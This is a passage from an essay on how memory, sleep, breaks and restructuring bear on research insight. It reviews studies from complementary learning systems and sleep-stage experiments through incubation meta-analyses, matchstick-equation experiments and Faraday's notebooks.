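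McClelland replied that the 1995 simulations had tested only the penguin, which conflicts with what the network had already learned about birds. He taught the same network about a trout that swims like other fish, or a cardinal that flies like other birds. The network learned either one quickly, without any interleaving and with almost no interference. Everything it learned about the trout pushed the weights towards treating it as a fish, so the error disappeared before it could change the weights used for other animals. With the penguin, one fact pushed the weights towards "bird" and the other towards "fish". These partly cancelled out, so the error lasted longer and did more damage to the shared weights.

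Kumaran and colleagues therefore amended the theory to say that the neocortex's learning speed depends on how well new material fits what it already contains. This changes a central claim, that the neocortex learns slowly, but the reason for having two systems still holds. The experiments also demonstrate fast learning only for things that are nearly familiar. McClelland, McNaughton and Lampinen acknowledge in *Integration of new information in memory* (2020) that the simulated trout had no features of its own and was just the salmon with a new name. The rats' new places were likewise right next to the old ones.

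Most new knowledge fits only partly with what a learner already knows, so the 2020 paper splits an item into parts. Suppose someone who knows a few birds learns about a new one. The features it shares with other birds can go into the existing structure at once, but the features that set it apart need a new branch, which still takes gradual, interleaved learning. The paper proposes saving time by interleaving mainly with similar items. To learn what distinguishes a hawk from a sparrow, a network would need to revisit other birds but not oak trees.

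The mathematician with the spikes may absorb a new lemma within days if, like the trout, it resembles things she already knows. A counterexample to something she has believed for years is more like the penguin. If people learn as these networks do, she will have to return to it many times, alongside the cases that made her believe the opposite, before her intuition changes. The most important research results often conflict with existing beliefs in this way.

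### Further challenges

In the original theory, generalisation was the job of the neocortex, but some experiments suggest that the hippocampus also contributes. People who have learned to pair A with B and B with C can soon work out that A and C belong together, and the hippocampus is involved when they do. One explanation is that the hippocampus stores a combined memory of A, B and C from the start. Kumaran and colleagues prefer a model called REMERGE, in which the hippocampus stores the two pairs separately and links them when needed. Thinking of A and C activates both pairs, both pairs activate B, and B then activates both pairs further. Kumaran and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence does not yet show which explanation is right, and that both may be right in different circumstances.

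It is also unclear whether memories ever leave the hippocampus completely. Some evidence suggests that a person needs the hippocampus or nearby areas to recall the details of an event for as long as those details last. In multiple trace theory, a rival account, each recall adds a new trace in the hippocampus. *Hebbian plasticity in parallel synaptic pathways* presents a model in which transfer can fail, so some memories depend on the hippocampus for life, and argues that this makes the model compatible with both theories. Someone who found a proof may therefore be able to recall its gist without the hippocampus but still need it to remember the afternoon they found it.

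Other studies have challenged the theory by reporting that people can learn quickly without a hippocampus. In a task called fast mapping, people see a familiar animal and an unfamiliar one and answer a question about "the numbat", from which they can infer that the name belongs to the unfamiliar animal. Some patients with extensive hippocampal damage seemed to retain such names, but other researchers have had difficulty replicating this. The finding would be a serious problem for the theory if it held up, because the link between a name and an animal is arbitrary and fits little that a person already knows.

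Interleaving may not always be the best way to teach people, either. In *Blocked training facilitates learning of multiple schemas*, people learned what to expect in different kinds of event, where the same cue could mean different things. They learned better when training covered one schema at a time. This need not contradict the theory, which concerns how the neocortex stores knowledge over long periods. A learner may first need to notice that there are two schemas, and replay can mix them afterwards. But it means a finding about networks does not translate directly into advice about how to study.

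### Expertise without new memories

Clive Wearing, an English conductor and specialist in early music, lost nearly all his ability to form new memories in 1985, when a viral infection destroyed much of his hippocampus on both sides. He could still read music, play the piano and conduct a choir, but soon after a piece ended, he forgot he had performed it. He filled diaries with entries saying he had just woken up for the first time, and he crossed out earlier entries because he did not remember writing them. The infection also damaged other parts of his brain and erased many older memories of his life, so his case is a less precise test than H.M.'s. But his musical skill, built up over decades, clearly no longer depended on his ability to form new memories.

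In a piece of music, each bar cues the performer to play the next, but research provides no such cues. If the mathematician suffered the same kind of damage, she would probably still know the dominated convergence theorem and when to use it. She might even prove a new lemma, if she could finish while she still had the whole argument in mind. The next morning she would remember neither the lemma nor why her first attempt had failed. She could read yesterday's notes, but they would seem like a stranger's work. With practice she might slowly get faster at certain calculations without remembering having done them. But she could not build up three years of familiarity with one problem, because each day's work would leave her almost where she had started.

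## Sleep, memory and insight

When the mathematician goes home at six with the spikes unsolved, a night's sleep might help consolidate what she learned that day. It might also help her suddenly see the answer the next morning, which psychologists call an insight. Sleep could help her memory without giving her any insight, and the evidence that it helps memory is much stronger than the evidence that it helps insight.

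### The sleeping brain

Researchers track sleep with electrodes on the scalp, which record the combined electrical activity of many brain cells. A sleeper usually starts in N1, a light sleep that lasts a few minutes. People who wake from N1 often say they were never asleep. In N2, the recording shows spindles, which are short bursts of about 11 to 15 waves per second. N3, or slow-wave sleep, has slow oscillations, in which large numbers of cells in the neocortex fall silent together (the down-phase) and then fire together (the up-phase) about once a second. N1, N2 and N3 make up non-REM sleep. REM sleep is named for its rapid eye movements, and dreams in it tend to be longer and more vivid. People go through several cycles a night, with most slow-wave sleep in the first half and most REM sleep in the second.

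The leading theory of how sleep helps memory depends on the timing of these events. Spindles tend to occur during the up-phase, and the hippocampus tends to replay recent experiences during spindles. The replay therefore reaches the neocortex while its cells are active and, according to the theory, most able to change their connections.

Researchers can test this by trying to trigger replay. In targeted memory reactivation, people learn something while they hear a sound or smell an odour, and an experimenter presents it again while they sleep. Afterwards they typically remember the cued items better than the uncued ones, an effect that *Effects of targeted memory reactivation during sleep at home* describes as well established. *Memory reactivation in slow wave sleep enhances relational learning in humans* (Santamaria, Kashif and colleagues, 2024) used the method to study how sleep connects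 memories. In this kind of task, people learn that A ranks above B, B above C, and so on, then work out how two items from different pairs compare. Sounds played in the up-phase of the slow oscillation improved these inferences, but only between the items furthest apart in the ranking.

### How much sleep helps memory

*Sleep Deprivation and Memory* (Newbury, Crowley and colleagues, 2021) combined five decades of experiments in which people missed at least one whole night of sleep. Losing sleep after learning reduced memory by 0.28 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average rested person would do better than about 61% of the sleep-deprived. The effect was larger when people were tested right after the sleepless night than when they had first caught up on sleep, so tiredness during the test probably caused some of it. Losing sleep before learning reduced memory by 0.62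 standard deviations. A researcher who works through the night may therefore lose less of what she has just learned than of what she tries to learn the next day.

Newbury and colleagues also found signs of publication bias, meaning that studies that find an effect are more likely to be published, so the true effects may be smaller. Early results can also mislead, as in a related set of studies in which several teams played bursts of noise to sleepers to strengthen their slow oscillations, then tested their memory for word pairs. Harlow, Jané and colleagues (2023), in *Memory retention following acoustic stimulation in slow-wave sleep*, found that the benefit was about one standard deviation in 2013, which is very large, and shrank steadily every year after that.

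It is also hard to tell how much of the benefit comes from sleep itself. Sleepers take in almost nothing new, so sleep might protect memories simply by keeping out experiences that would interfere with them. A well-known experiment by Ellenbogen and colleagues suggested that sleep does more than this, because people who had slept forgot less of a list of word pairs when they then learned a second, competing list. But *The role of sleep for memory consolidation* (Abel, Nickl and colleagues, 2023) points out that the sample was small and that later reports were mixed. Sitting quietly with closed eyes may also help. *Resting States and Memory Consolidation* (Humiston, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) reports an average benefit for verbal memory of 0.38 standard deviations across ten studies, though its own replication found no significant effect.

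Sleep appears to modestly improve how well people retain what they have learned. After an experiment with a hidden rule, researchers began to study closely whether sleep also helps people solve problems.

### A hidden rule in strings of digits

In 2004 Ullrich Wagner and colleagues gave people the number reduction task. In each trial, the person sees a string of eight digits, each of them 1, 4 or 9, and compares the first two. If they are the same, the answer is that digit, and if they differ, the answer is the remaining one of the three. The person then compares this answer with the next digit, and continues to the end of the string. For the string 14491919, the seven answers are 9, 1, 4, 9, 9, 4 and 1. Only the last one counts as the solution.

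Wagner and colleagues did not tell participants that the last three answers always mirror the three before them (here 1, 4, 9 and then 9, 4, 1), so the second answer is always the same as the last. Anyone who notices this can stop after two steps instead of seven, and the experimenter can tell when they noticed from the sudden drop in their solving time.

After some practice, people either slept for eight hours, stayed awake all night or stayed awake during the day. The experiment used two waking groups because people who stay up all night are tired when they return to the task, and people who stay awake during the day practise and return at different times from the sleepers. According to *Insights into sleep's role for insight* (Verleger, Rose and colleagues, 2013), a review Wagner co-wrote, about 20% of people discovered the rule without sleep, and a night's sleep tripled that share.

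### Light sleep or deeper sleep

If sleep does help, researchers want to know which stage is responsible. In *Sleep onset is a creative sweet spot*, Lacaux, Andrillon and colleagues (2021) used the same task with a 20-minute rest instead of a night. They borrowed a technique attributed to Thomas Edison, who supposedly napped holding metal balls so that the noise of their fall would wake him as he dozed off. The 103 participants reclined in a dark room, each holding a light plastic cup. Lacaux and colleagues excluded the 16 who had found the rule before resting and grouped the others by how deeply they had slept.

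People who reached N1 but went no deeper did best, although they spent only about a minute in it on average. Those who found the rule did so only after about 94 more trials, roughly half an hour after waking, and people who had stayed awake took about as long. Seeing dreamlike images while dozing off did not seem to make a difference.

Löwe, Petzka and colleagues (2025), in *N2 sleep promotes the occurrence of ‘aha’ moments*, tried to confirm this with the same kind of cup, another 20-minute rest and a different task. Their 90 participants saw clouds of moving orange or purple dots and learned from feedback which of two keys to press. For the first 350 trials, only the direction of movement mattered, and on the hardest trials it was so difficult to see that people did little better than guess. After that, the colour also indicated the right key, but participants weren't told. They did 50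 trials with the colour rule before resting and several hundred afterwards. Anyone who noticed the rule improved abruptly, becoming accurate on even the hardest trials. Löwe and colleagues excluded people who noticed it too early or had poor recordings, which left 68 to analyse.

| Sleep during the rest | Found the number rule (Lacaux and colleagues) | Found the colour rule (Löwe and colleagues) |
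|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 49 (31%) | 10 of 18 (56%) |
| N1 only | 20 of 24 (83%) | 14 of 22 (64%) |
| N2 | 2 of 14 (14%) | 24 of 28 (86%) |

Before collecting data, Löwe and colleagues preregistered their main prediction that N1 would help and N2 would hurt, as in the earlier study. Neither happened. The advantage of N2 over staying awake was an unplanned and fairly weak finding (p = 0.038). It would not survive a strict correction for comparing three groups in pairs, which requires a p-value below about 0.017. The difference between N2 and N1 was not significant (p = 0.1), although a separate Bayesian analysis favoured N2 more clearly.

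The researchers also measured sleep depth on a continuous scale, based on how steeply the strength of the brain's electrical activity falls from slow to fast frequencies. This measure predicted insight better than sleep stages did. They suggest that deeper sleep may weaken connections throughout the brain, including those behind the old strategy, so that people return to the task less influenced by it. They describe this as speculation, and it is still unclear whether this weakening happens during non-REM sleep.

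In both studies, though, people who slept at all, whether in N1 or N2, found the rule more often than people who stayed awake, by 58% to 31% in the first study and 76% to 56% in the second. However, neither team decided who would sleep, and people who can doze off in a laboratory chair may also be calmer or less attached to their first strategy. Lacaux and colleagues had even recruited people who fall asleep easily. In their study, only three of the 16 people who discovered the rule before the rest break went on to have N1 without deeper sleep, so the N1 sleepers were probably not just better at the task, but the sample is too small to be sure.

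### Video games, riddles and magic tricks

Beijamini, Valentin and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem in *Sleep Facilitates Problem Solving With No Additional Gain Through Targeted Memory Reactivation* by randomly assigning people to a night's sleep or a day awake. The participants had first spent ten minutes stuck on a level of a video game. They had been using a crane to move boxes, but the solution was to pick up the character with it. After about ten hours, 62% of the sleepers solved the level, compared with 24% of those who stayed awake. Each group had only 21 people, and the sleepers took the final test in the morning while the others took it in the evening.

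A second experiment by Beijamini and colleagues makes this result harder to interpret. They played sounds from the game to people in slow-wave sleep, in REM sleep or while awake, and 56%, 58% and 57% of them, respectively, solved the level. The sounds did not raise the sleepers' success rate above that in the first experiment, but the people who stayed awake now did as well as the sleepers. Hearing the game may have reminded them of the problem. The earlier 24% may also have been unusually low by chance.

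Other studies have found no benefit from sleep. In *Sleep Does Not Promote Solving Classical Insight Problems and Magic Tricks*, Schönauer, Brodt and colleagues (2018) tested 77 people on well-known puzzles and asked them to explain how magic tricks worked. In *Ill-Defined Problem Solving Does Not Benefit From Daytime Napping*, people worked on problems without a single right answer. The solutions of those who napped were no better or more creative than the solutions of those who stayed awake.

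*REM sleep favors the restructuring of problem-related semantic associations* (Bieth, Decat and colleagues, 2026) is the most informative of these negative results because it measured changes in memory separately from success at the problem. Participants heard a riddle: Zoe throws a stone and it lands in the sky. How is this possible? The answer is that she is playing hopscotch, and French children call the last part of the court "the sky". Before and after a 90-minute break, participants saw all 190 possible pairs of 20 words connected with the riddle and rated how closely related each pair was. Some napped during the break, while others worked on a 1,000-piece jigsaw puzzle.

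After REM sleep, people rated distant ideas as more closely related than people who had stayed awake did, and some strong but unhelpful associations had weakened. These changes ought to help with the riddle, but only 5 of the 44 people who reached REM sleep solved it, compared with 1 of the 20 who had only non-REM sleep and 4 of the 20 who stayed awake. Only ten people solved it in total, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit. It does show that sleep can change how people connect the ideas in a problem even when most of them don't solve it.

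### Cueing unsolved puzzles and steering dreams

Stories of discoveries made in dreams are common, and *Experimentally inducing dreams of remote emotional memory* reports that people who dream about a task they recently learned often improve more at it. But caring a lot about a task might make a person both dream about it and do well at it. To find out whether the dream helps, an experimenter has to influence what people dream about.

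Konkoly, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *Creative problem-solving after experimentally provoking dreams of unsolved puzzles during REM sleep*, tried to make 20 people dream about puzzles they had failed to solve. Nearly all of them often had lucid dreams, in which the dreamer knows they are dreaming. Each puzzle had its own soundtrack. Participants went to bed after failing to solve four puzzles. When they were in REM sleep later that night, the experimenters played the soundtracks of two of the four, chosen at random. The participants had agreed to work on a puzzle if they heard its soundtrack in a dream, and to signal this by sniffing.

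The sounds made people dream more about the cued puzzles. In the morning, they solved 30% of those and 22% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They solved 42% of the puzzles they had dreamed about and 17% of the rest, but the experimenters had not chosen which puzzles these were. Deliberate effort in a dream did not seem to help much. People solved one of the nine puzzles they remembered dreaming about while lucid.

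After seeing these results, Konkoly and colleagues looked separately at the 12 people who had dreamed more about their cued puzzles than about the others. This group solved 40% of the cued puzzles and 20% of the rest. This is weaker evidence that dreaming helped than it looks, because people may tend to dream about puzzles they are already close to solving. If so, someone who happened to be cued with the two puzzles she had nearly solved would be more likely both to end up in this group and to solve those puzzles in the morning, even if the dreams did nothing.

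An earlier experiment by Kristin Sanders and colleagues in 2019, which Konkoly and colleagues describe, had a clearer result. People slept at home with a wearable device that played the soundtracks of unsolved puzzles during slow-wave sleep. The next day they solved 32% of the cued puzzles and 21% of the others. Cueing during sleep therefore raised the overall success rate in one of these three experiments. In *Targeted dream incubation at sleep onset increases post-sleep creative performance* (2023), Haar Horowitz, Esfahany and colleagues used spoken prompts to steer dreams in the first minutes of sleep. People prompted to dream about trees later did better at creative tasks about trees than people who had napped without a prompt or thought about trees while awake. These tasks rewarded a range of original ideas, which differs from finding the one step that makes a proof work.

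### Why the results conflict

Differences between the tasks probably explain part of this. In a hidden-rule task, every trial is another example of the rule, so a sleeper has many examples to compare and sees more after waking. A riddle doesn't provide multiple examples, and solving it depends on questioning an assumption. Löwe and colleagues cite a review in which Lerner and Gluck argue that sleep is especially useful for extracting hidden regularities. The video game does not fit this explanation well, because its solution was a new use for a familiar tool. Konkoly and colleagues suggest instead that some studies found no benefit because they gave people ten or more problems at once, and the problems may have interfered with one another. That could account for some of the negative results, but the people in the hopscotch study had only one riddle.

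How people slept also matters. A full night includes every sleep stage several times, whereas a 20-minute nap may include only a few minutes of N2 before the sleeper drops a cup and wakes. Lacaux and colleagues suggest that such interruptions might explain why their N2 group did so badly. But Löwe and colleagues used the same procedure and their N2 group did best, so the interruptions cannot be the whole explanation. Differences between the tasks could matter too. Lacaux and colleagues told people the basic rules, and the shortcut was available from the start. In Löwe and colleagues' dot task, people learned by trial and error, and the shortcut appeared only after they had settled into a habit.

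Many of these groups are so small that chance may explain much of the disagreement. The N2 group in the study by Lacaux and colleagues had 14 people, and its low success rate did not differ significantly from that of the people who stayed awake. Sleep probably helps people notice a rule that runs through many examples. The evidence that particular sleep stages matter is much weaker, as is the evidence that sleep helps people solve puzzles in general.

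### From a night's sleep to years of research

The memory findings extend fairly naturally to research, because the mathematician learns new lemmas, definitions and reasons for failure every day. Over three years, even a modest benefit from each night's sleep applies to many of them. She also has to learn new things the next morning, when a lost night of sleep would do the most harm.

The findings on insight are much harder to extend to the mathematician's work. The participants worked for minutes or hours on problems that someone had already solved, and they usually had one night or one nap, whereas she has slept on her problem hundreds of times. If she is missing a pattern in the cases she has worked out, such as how the width of the spikes depends on their height, she is a little like someone who has seen many strings of digits. But if the proof requires a tool she hasn't learned, sleep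 won't supply it.

In a study closer to real work, the psychologist Deirdre Barrett asked college students to try to dream about a real problem, such as their homework. According to the review *Creativity*, within a week half of them had dreamed about the problem, and a quarter had a dream that contained an answer. But the students were also thinking about their problems during the day, and these figures do not show how many would have found an answer without the dreams.

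## Setting a problem aside and seeing it differently

Researchers often say that the answer to a hard problem came to them while they were doing something else. Psychologists use the word incubation for the time between setting an unsolved problem aside and returning to it. A night's sleep counts, but most experiments on incubation use waking breaks of a few minutes.

### Poincaré's omnibus

Around 1880 the French mathematician Henri Poincaré was studying what he called Fuchsian functions. Just as the sine of an angle stays the same when the angle grows by a full turn, a Fuchsian function keeps its value under a family of more complicated transformations. As Poincaré recalled in *L'Invention Mathématique*, he proved during a sleepless night that a class of these functions existed, then deliberately worked out how to write them as a quotient of two series. Soon afterwards he left Caen for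 a geological excursion, and the journey made him forget his mathematics. As he stepped onto an omnibus, he suddenly realised that his transformations were the same as those of non-Euclidean geometry, in which Euclid's rule about parallel lines does not hold. He felt certain of it, went on with his conversation, and checked the result when he got home.

Poincaré thought that rest might have refreshed his mind, but he considered it more likely that his mind had gone on working unconsciously. In 1926 Graham Wallas drew on this account to divide creative thinking into four stages: preparation (the work in Caen), incubation (the excursion), illumination (the omnibus) and verification (the check at home). He also described a feeling at the start of illumination that an idea is about to arrive, and advised people who notice it to avoid distractions. The mathematician Jacques Hadamard adopted the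 four stages in 1945 and, like Poincaré, believed in unconscious work.

Such recollections are weak evidence. Gilhooly (2016), in *Incubation and Intuition in Creative Problem Solving*, points out that Poincaré was describing events from nearly 30 years earlier, although he was still an active mathematician and could have chosen recent ones. Other famous accounts have proved false, including the stories that Kekulé discovered the benzene ring in a dream and that Coleridge composed *Kubla Khan* in a dream. People also have little reason to record the excursions on which nothing occurred to them.

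Even someone who accurately remembers when an idea arrived may not know what produced it. Kaplan and Davidson (1989), in *Hatching a Theory of Incubation Effects*, quote the scientist J. E. Teeple, who had sudden revelations while reading detective stories on trains. Once he checked the time and found that he had been looking at the same page for about three-quarters of an hour without taking it in. He concluded that he had been thinking hard about his problem and had forgotten doing so. Kaplan and Davidson suggest that in such deep concentration, each intermediate result may leave working memory before it can enter long-term memory, so the thinker has an answer but doesn't know where it came from.

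### How much a break helps

In the standard experiment, one group works on a problem, does something else for a while, and then returns to the problem. A control group spends the same total time on the problem without a break, for example twenty minutes in a row instead of ten minutes before the break and ten after.

Sio and Ormerod's *Does incubation enhance problem solving?* (2009) combined the results of 117 such studies. On average, people who took a break scored 0.29 standard deviations higher than people who didn't (d = 0.29). The standard deviation measures how much people's scores vary. The benefit was larger when people had worked longer before the break. It was also larger for divergent tasks, such as thinking of many new uses for a brick, than for insight problems, which have one solution that is hard to see. A demanding task during the break reduced the benefit. For insight problems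 involving words, an easy task during the break worked better than rest, so recovery from tiredness probably isn't the whole explanation.

*Exploration of impact of incubation on creativity* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) found a larger average effect, d = 0.393 (95% confidence interval 0.253 to 0.533), from 195 effect sizes in 52 studies. If people who took no break thought of 10 uses for a brick on average, with a standard deviation of 4, an effect of this size would mean about 11.6 uses for people who took one. The average person who took a break would do better than about 65% of those who did not. Unlike Sio and Ormerod, Liu and colleagues found that it made no difference how demanding the break was, which casts some doubt on the advice to fill a break with something easy.

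Both averages may be too high because of publication bias. Researchers can check for this by plotting each study's effect against its precision. Small studies give more scattered results than large ones, so the points should form a symmetrical upside-down funnel. If small studies with disappointing results went unpublished, one side of the funnel will be partly empty. Statisticians can test for this gap and estimate what the average would be if the missing studies were included.

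Correcting for publication bias made a large difference in a related field. *The Impact of Creativity Training on Creative Performance*, which Sio co-wrote, covered 169 studies of courses meant to make people more creative. The average effect fell from 0.53 to about 0.3 after the correction. If research on incubation were inflated in the same proportion, the figure of 0.393 would fall to a little over 0.2. This is only an illustration, but an average based on many small experiments should be treated with caution. An experiment needs about 100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting even the full effect of 0.393.

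### Why a break might help

Psychologists have proposed several explanations. More than one may be right, since a single break could help in different ways.

| Explanation | What happens during the break | What should follow if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Unnoticed conscious work | People think about the problem now and then, and forget doing so | They do worse at whatever task fills the break |
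| Forgetting | A misleading approach fades from memory | Breaks help most after a misleading start, and longer ones help more |
| Change of context | Attention moves elsewhere, so people come back with a fresh start | Even a short break helps, whatever fills it |
| Chance cues | Something reminds people of a useful idea | The benefit depends on what they happen to meet |
| Unconscious work | The mind goes on processing the problem outside awareness | A break helps even if it comes before the first attempt |

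Gilhooly and his colleagues tested for unnoticed conscious work on the main problem by giving people anagrams or mental rotation puzzles during the break. Anyone still thinking about the main problem should have done worse on the puzzles than people who had no other problem to think about. The people with a main problem did no worse, and in a later experiment they did significantly better at mental rotation. Those who did well on the puzzles also tended, if anything, to do well on the main problem afterwards. Dividing their attention between the two should have produced the opposite pattern.

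In *Inspired by Distraction*, Baird, Smallwood and colleagues (2012) monitored what people thought about during the break. People who more often thought about the problem did no better on it afterwards. Gilhooly concludes that psychologists can safely rule out conscious work during the break as the explanation. That seems right for short laboratory breaks filled with puzzles, but Teeple had nothing to do on his train except read. A researcher also has plenty of time on evenings and holidays to think about a problem, and she may later forget that she did.

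People can stay stuck on an approach that does not work because it keeps coming back to mind, which is called fixation. In theory, a break helps by letting them forget that approach. In one experiment that Gilhooly describes, people attempted word puzzles with misleading cues. After a break, they were more likely to solve a puzzle if they had forgotten its cue, and they forgot more cues after longer breaks. This fits the theory well, although an experimenter's cue is probably easier to forget than an approach someone has developed over several weeks.

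The psychologist Herbert Simon argued that people forget the details of their failed attempts but keep the useful facts they learned along the way. His theory depends on this selectiveness, because forgetting everything would only return them to the beginning, as when someone restarts an AI model with an empty context. The mathematician with the spikes therefore needs the dominated convergence theorem to stop being the first thing she thinks of, but she can keep her record of why it failed.

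An experiment by Segal suggests that people may not have to forget anything to benefit from a break. He asked them to find the total area of a square and a parallelogram that overlapped. The problem becomes easy once they see the figure as two right-angled triangles that slide together into a rectangle. When people felt stuck, some took a break of 4 or 12 minutes and did a crossword or looked through newspapers. The break helped, but neither its length nor the activity made a difference. Segal concluded that moving attention away from the problem was enough. If the break worked by letting people forget, the longer one should have helped more, though his experiment may have been too small to detect a modest difference.

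Chance cues are harder to study, because an experimenter has to supply the coincidence. In the legend, Archimedes was wondering how to measure the volume of a crown when he noticed the water rise in his bath. Kaplan and Davidson cite experiments in which hints and seemingly irrelevant events helped people solve problems, some of whom could not recall the hint afterwards. Those people might well credit the unconscious. If chance cues explain the benefit of breaks, laboratory studies probably underestimate the value of long ones, since a week of ordinary life supplies far more possible cues than ten minutes of anagrams. But the benefit is then unpredictable, and a cue helps only someone who knows the problem well enough to recognise its relevance.

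### What the unconscious might do

The main evidence for unconscious work comes from experiments in which people hear a problem and then do something else before they start on it. They have not yet tired of the problem or become fixated on a bad approach, so neither rest nor forgetting can explain a benefit. When Gilhooly's group asked for unusual uses of everyday objects, people who had this early break produced more ideas, and more novel ones, than people who took a break halfway through. Both groups did better than people with no break.

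Another test varies the task people do during the break. If they are still working unconsciously on a verbal problem, a verbal task should interfere with that work more than a spatial one. If breaks help through forgetting, a verbal task should be better, because it interferes more with the memory of misleading approaches. Gilhooly argues that his group's results also favour unconscious work. In a commentary on his article, Yuan and Shen (2016) agree that unconscious work is important in divergent thinking, though they propose a complementary account that combines two kinds of mental process.

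These findings don't mean that the unconscious can write a proof, because listing uses for a brick requires no chain of reasoning and any idea that comes to mind can count. Gilhooly also describes a study with puzzles in which people look for one word that goes with three others, such as "cheese" for "cottage", "blue" and "mouse". Even when people failed to solve a puzzle, an early break made the solution word more active in memory. Unconscious work may consist only of activity spreading from one idea to related ones until one of them reaches awareness.

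Kaplan and Davidson argue that ideas can become more or less accessible without a person's awareness, but that solving a problem in a sequence of steps is always conscious, even if the person later forgets doing it. This fits what psychologists know about working memory, because a person following several steps must keep the result of one active while working out the next. It also fits Poincaré's account, in which a single connection between two things he knew well came to him on the omnibus, and he did the checking consciously.

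### Restructuring a problem

Poincaré saw that two things he had treated as separate were the same. Psychologists call this restructuring, which is a change in how someone represents a problem that can happen in a moment and lets them see moves they had missed.

Stellan Ohlsson developed a theory of how this works, which Knoblich, Ohlsson and colleagues (1999), in *Constraint Relaxation and Chunk Decomposition in Insight Problem Solving*, turned into testable predictions. When people meet a problem, it reminds them of earlier problems, and these determine which moves they consider. If none of those moves works, they reach an impasse, in which they have no idea what to do next. To get past it, they have to change how they see the problem, and the theory describes two ways of doing so:

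- They can drop a constraint, which is an assumption about what counts as a solution. Someone looking for the key to a locked door in an emergency may realise that it is acceptable to damage the door, and look for an axe.
- They can break up a chunk. People recognise chunks automatically, which can hide the parts they need.

Knoblich and colleagues tested the theory with false equations in Roman numerals made of matchsticks, each of which the solver has to make true by moving a single stick. In III = III + III, most people try to change the numbers, as they would in ordinary arithmetic, but no such move works. The solution is to turn the vertical stick of the plus sign horizontal, which gives III = III = III. To find it, the solver must stop assuming that the plus sign is fixed and that an equation has to contain a calculation.

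The theory predicts that people will give up a narrow assumption, such as one about a single number, more readily than one about the form of the whole equation. They should also find it easier to break VII into V, I and I, which are meaningful on their own, than to break X into two slanted sticks, which are not. Twenty students who knew Roman numerals had up to five minutes for each equation. They then worked on new equations that required the same kinds of change.

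| Equation | Solution | What the solver has to realise | Median time, first set | Median time, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VI = VII + I | VII = VI + I | A number can change | 40 seconds | 33 seconds |
| I = II + II | I = III − II | A plus sign can change too | 155 seconds | 38 seconds |
| III = III + III | III = III = III | An equation need not contain a calculation | 300 seconds (the limit) | 10 seconds |
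| XI = III + III | VI = III + III | An X is made of two sticks | 140 seconds | 42 seconds |

The results for the first set followed the predicted order, and a second experiment with 38 people and new equations gave similar times. In the second set, the differences almost disappeared. One change of view apparently made every later problem of that kind easy. But the experimenters told people the solution whenever they ran out of time, which happened to at least half of them on III = III + III. Their speed on the second set therefore shows that a new way of seeing a problem lasts, even when someone else supplied it, though it is weaker evidence of how people find one.

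*An eye movement study of insight problem solving* tracked where 24 people looked as they worked on matchstick equations, and its results also agreed with three of the theory's predictions. Öllinger, Jones and Knoblich used equations that required two moves to test the objection that some problems are hard only because people choose moves by a poor rule of thumb. The amount of restructuring strongly affected how many people succeeded, while the usefulness of ordinary rules of thumb made very little difference. They argue that such rules begin to help only once a person has the right representation.

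The students in these experiments took no breaks, yet many still restructured the problem within a few minutes. Ohlsson and Knoblich treat restructuring as an involuntary response to repeated failure, so someone has to fail for a while before it happens. This may be why working longer before a break makes the break more helpful. The break could then help by weakening the first representation of the problem, making it easier for another to replace it.

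The mathematician has already restructured her problem once, when she stopped looking for a single curve above all the others and instead asked how much area the spikes contain. Unlike the students, she had no guarantee that a solution existed or that she could reach it in one move.

### Physicists and writers at work

*When the Muses Strike* (Gable, Hopper and Schooler, 2019) reports the closest evidence from real work. Every night for two weeks, 45 theoretical physicists and 53 professional writers described their most important creative idea of the day, if they had one, and what they had been doing and thinking about when it came. Six months later they received their descriptions and rated the ideas again. A second study followed 27 physicists and 60 writers for one week and had them rate their ideas again after three months.

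Gable and colleagues attributed an idea to mind wandering only if the person had been doing something unrelated to work and thinking about something other than the problem. About 20% of the ideas qualified in the first study and 19% in the second. Gable and colleagues describe the figure as roughly the same for both professions, but it must have been lower for the physicists, because only 12% of their ideas in the second study came while they were doing something unrelated to work, whatever they were thinking about.

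Mind wandering produced a larger share of ideas when people had been stuck. In the first study, it produced 26% of the ideas about problems at an impasse, compared with 14% of the ideas about problems that were progressing steadily. In the second study, the figures were 20% and 9%. We would expect this difference if breaks help people escape from fixation. Even so, at least 74% of the ideas about problems at an impasse came while people were working or thinking about the problem.

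These figures do not show that time away from work is especially productive. If someone spends half the day on other things and has a fifth of their ideas during that time, they have ideas at a quarter of the rate they do while working. The study also had no control group, so some of these people might have had the same idea sooner if they had stayed at their desks. They reported their ideas the same evening, not 30 years later, but they could still have forgotten brief periods of conscious thought, as Teeple did.

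The participants rated their ideas from mind wandering as no better or worse than their other ideas, both at the time and months later. They at first rated ideas that had felt like an "aha" moment as more important than their other ideas, by 1.0 point on a seven-point scale in the first study and 0.7 in the second. But these ratings later fell by about 0.75 points more than the ratings of other ideas, which removed nearly all of the difference. Poincaré felt certain on the omnibus and turned out to be right, but he still had good reason to check the result.

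## Research notebooks as external memory

Teeple could not say how he had found his answers on the train, because he had kept no record of the steps. Researchers usually record more. The psychologist Ryan Tweney points out in *Faraday's notebooks* (1991) that scientists depend on notes just as students do, and that most of them write down far more than their data.

A note stays the same while the writer's memory changes. Once the mathematician with the spikes has written down that the dominated convergence theorem doesn't apply because every curve above all the spikes has infinite area under it, she can forget the details and still find the reason on paper months later. Forgetting may even help her, if breaks work partly through forgetting.

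A notebook also lets her compare things she could never keep in mind together. Two pages of estimates written five months apart contain far more than four chunks, but she can put them side by side and notice that they rest on different assumptions. To do this she has to remember that both pages exist and then find them, and a computer search helps only with finding them. A scientist named Ferro, one of several whose note-taking habits Pain collected, found it almost impossible to come across forgotten things in a digital notebook the way people do when they leaf through paper, so Ferro began to tag stray ideas and questions "random" and browse them now and then. According to Asimov Press' *A Brief History of Lab Notebooks*, Newton went back to his "Waste Book" so often throughout his life that the surviving volume is badly worn.

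### Faraday's numbers and slips

Michael Faraday, the English physicist who discovered electromagnetic induction in 1831, thought he had a poor memory. He complained about it in a letter when he was 30, and more often as he grew older. He had kept notebooks since his teens, on the advice of a popular self-improvement book, and at 24 or 25 he copied out and adapted a version of the method of loci. Tweney estimates that Faraday's main laboratory record covers about 30,000 experiments, including those that failed.

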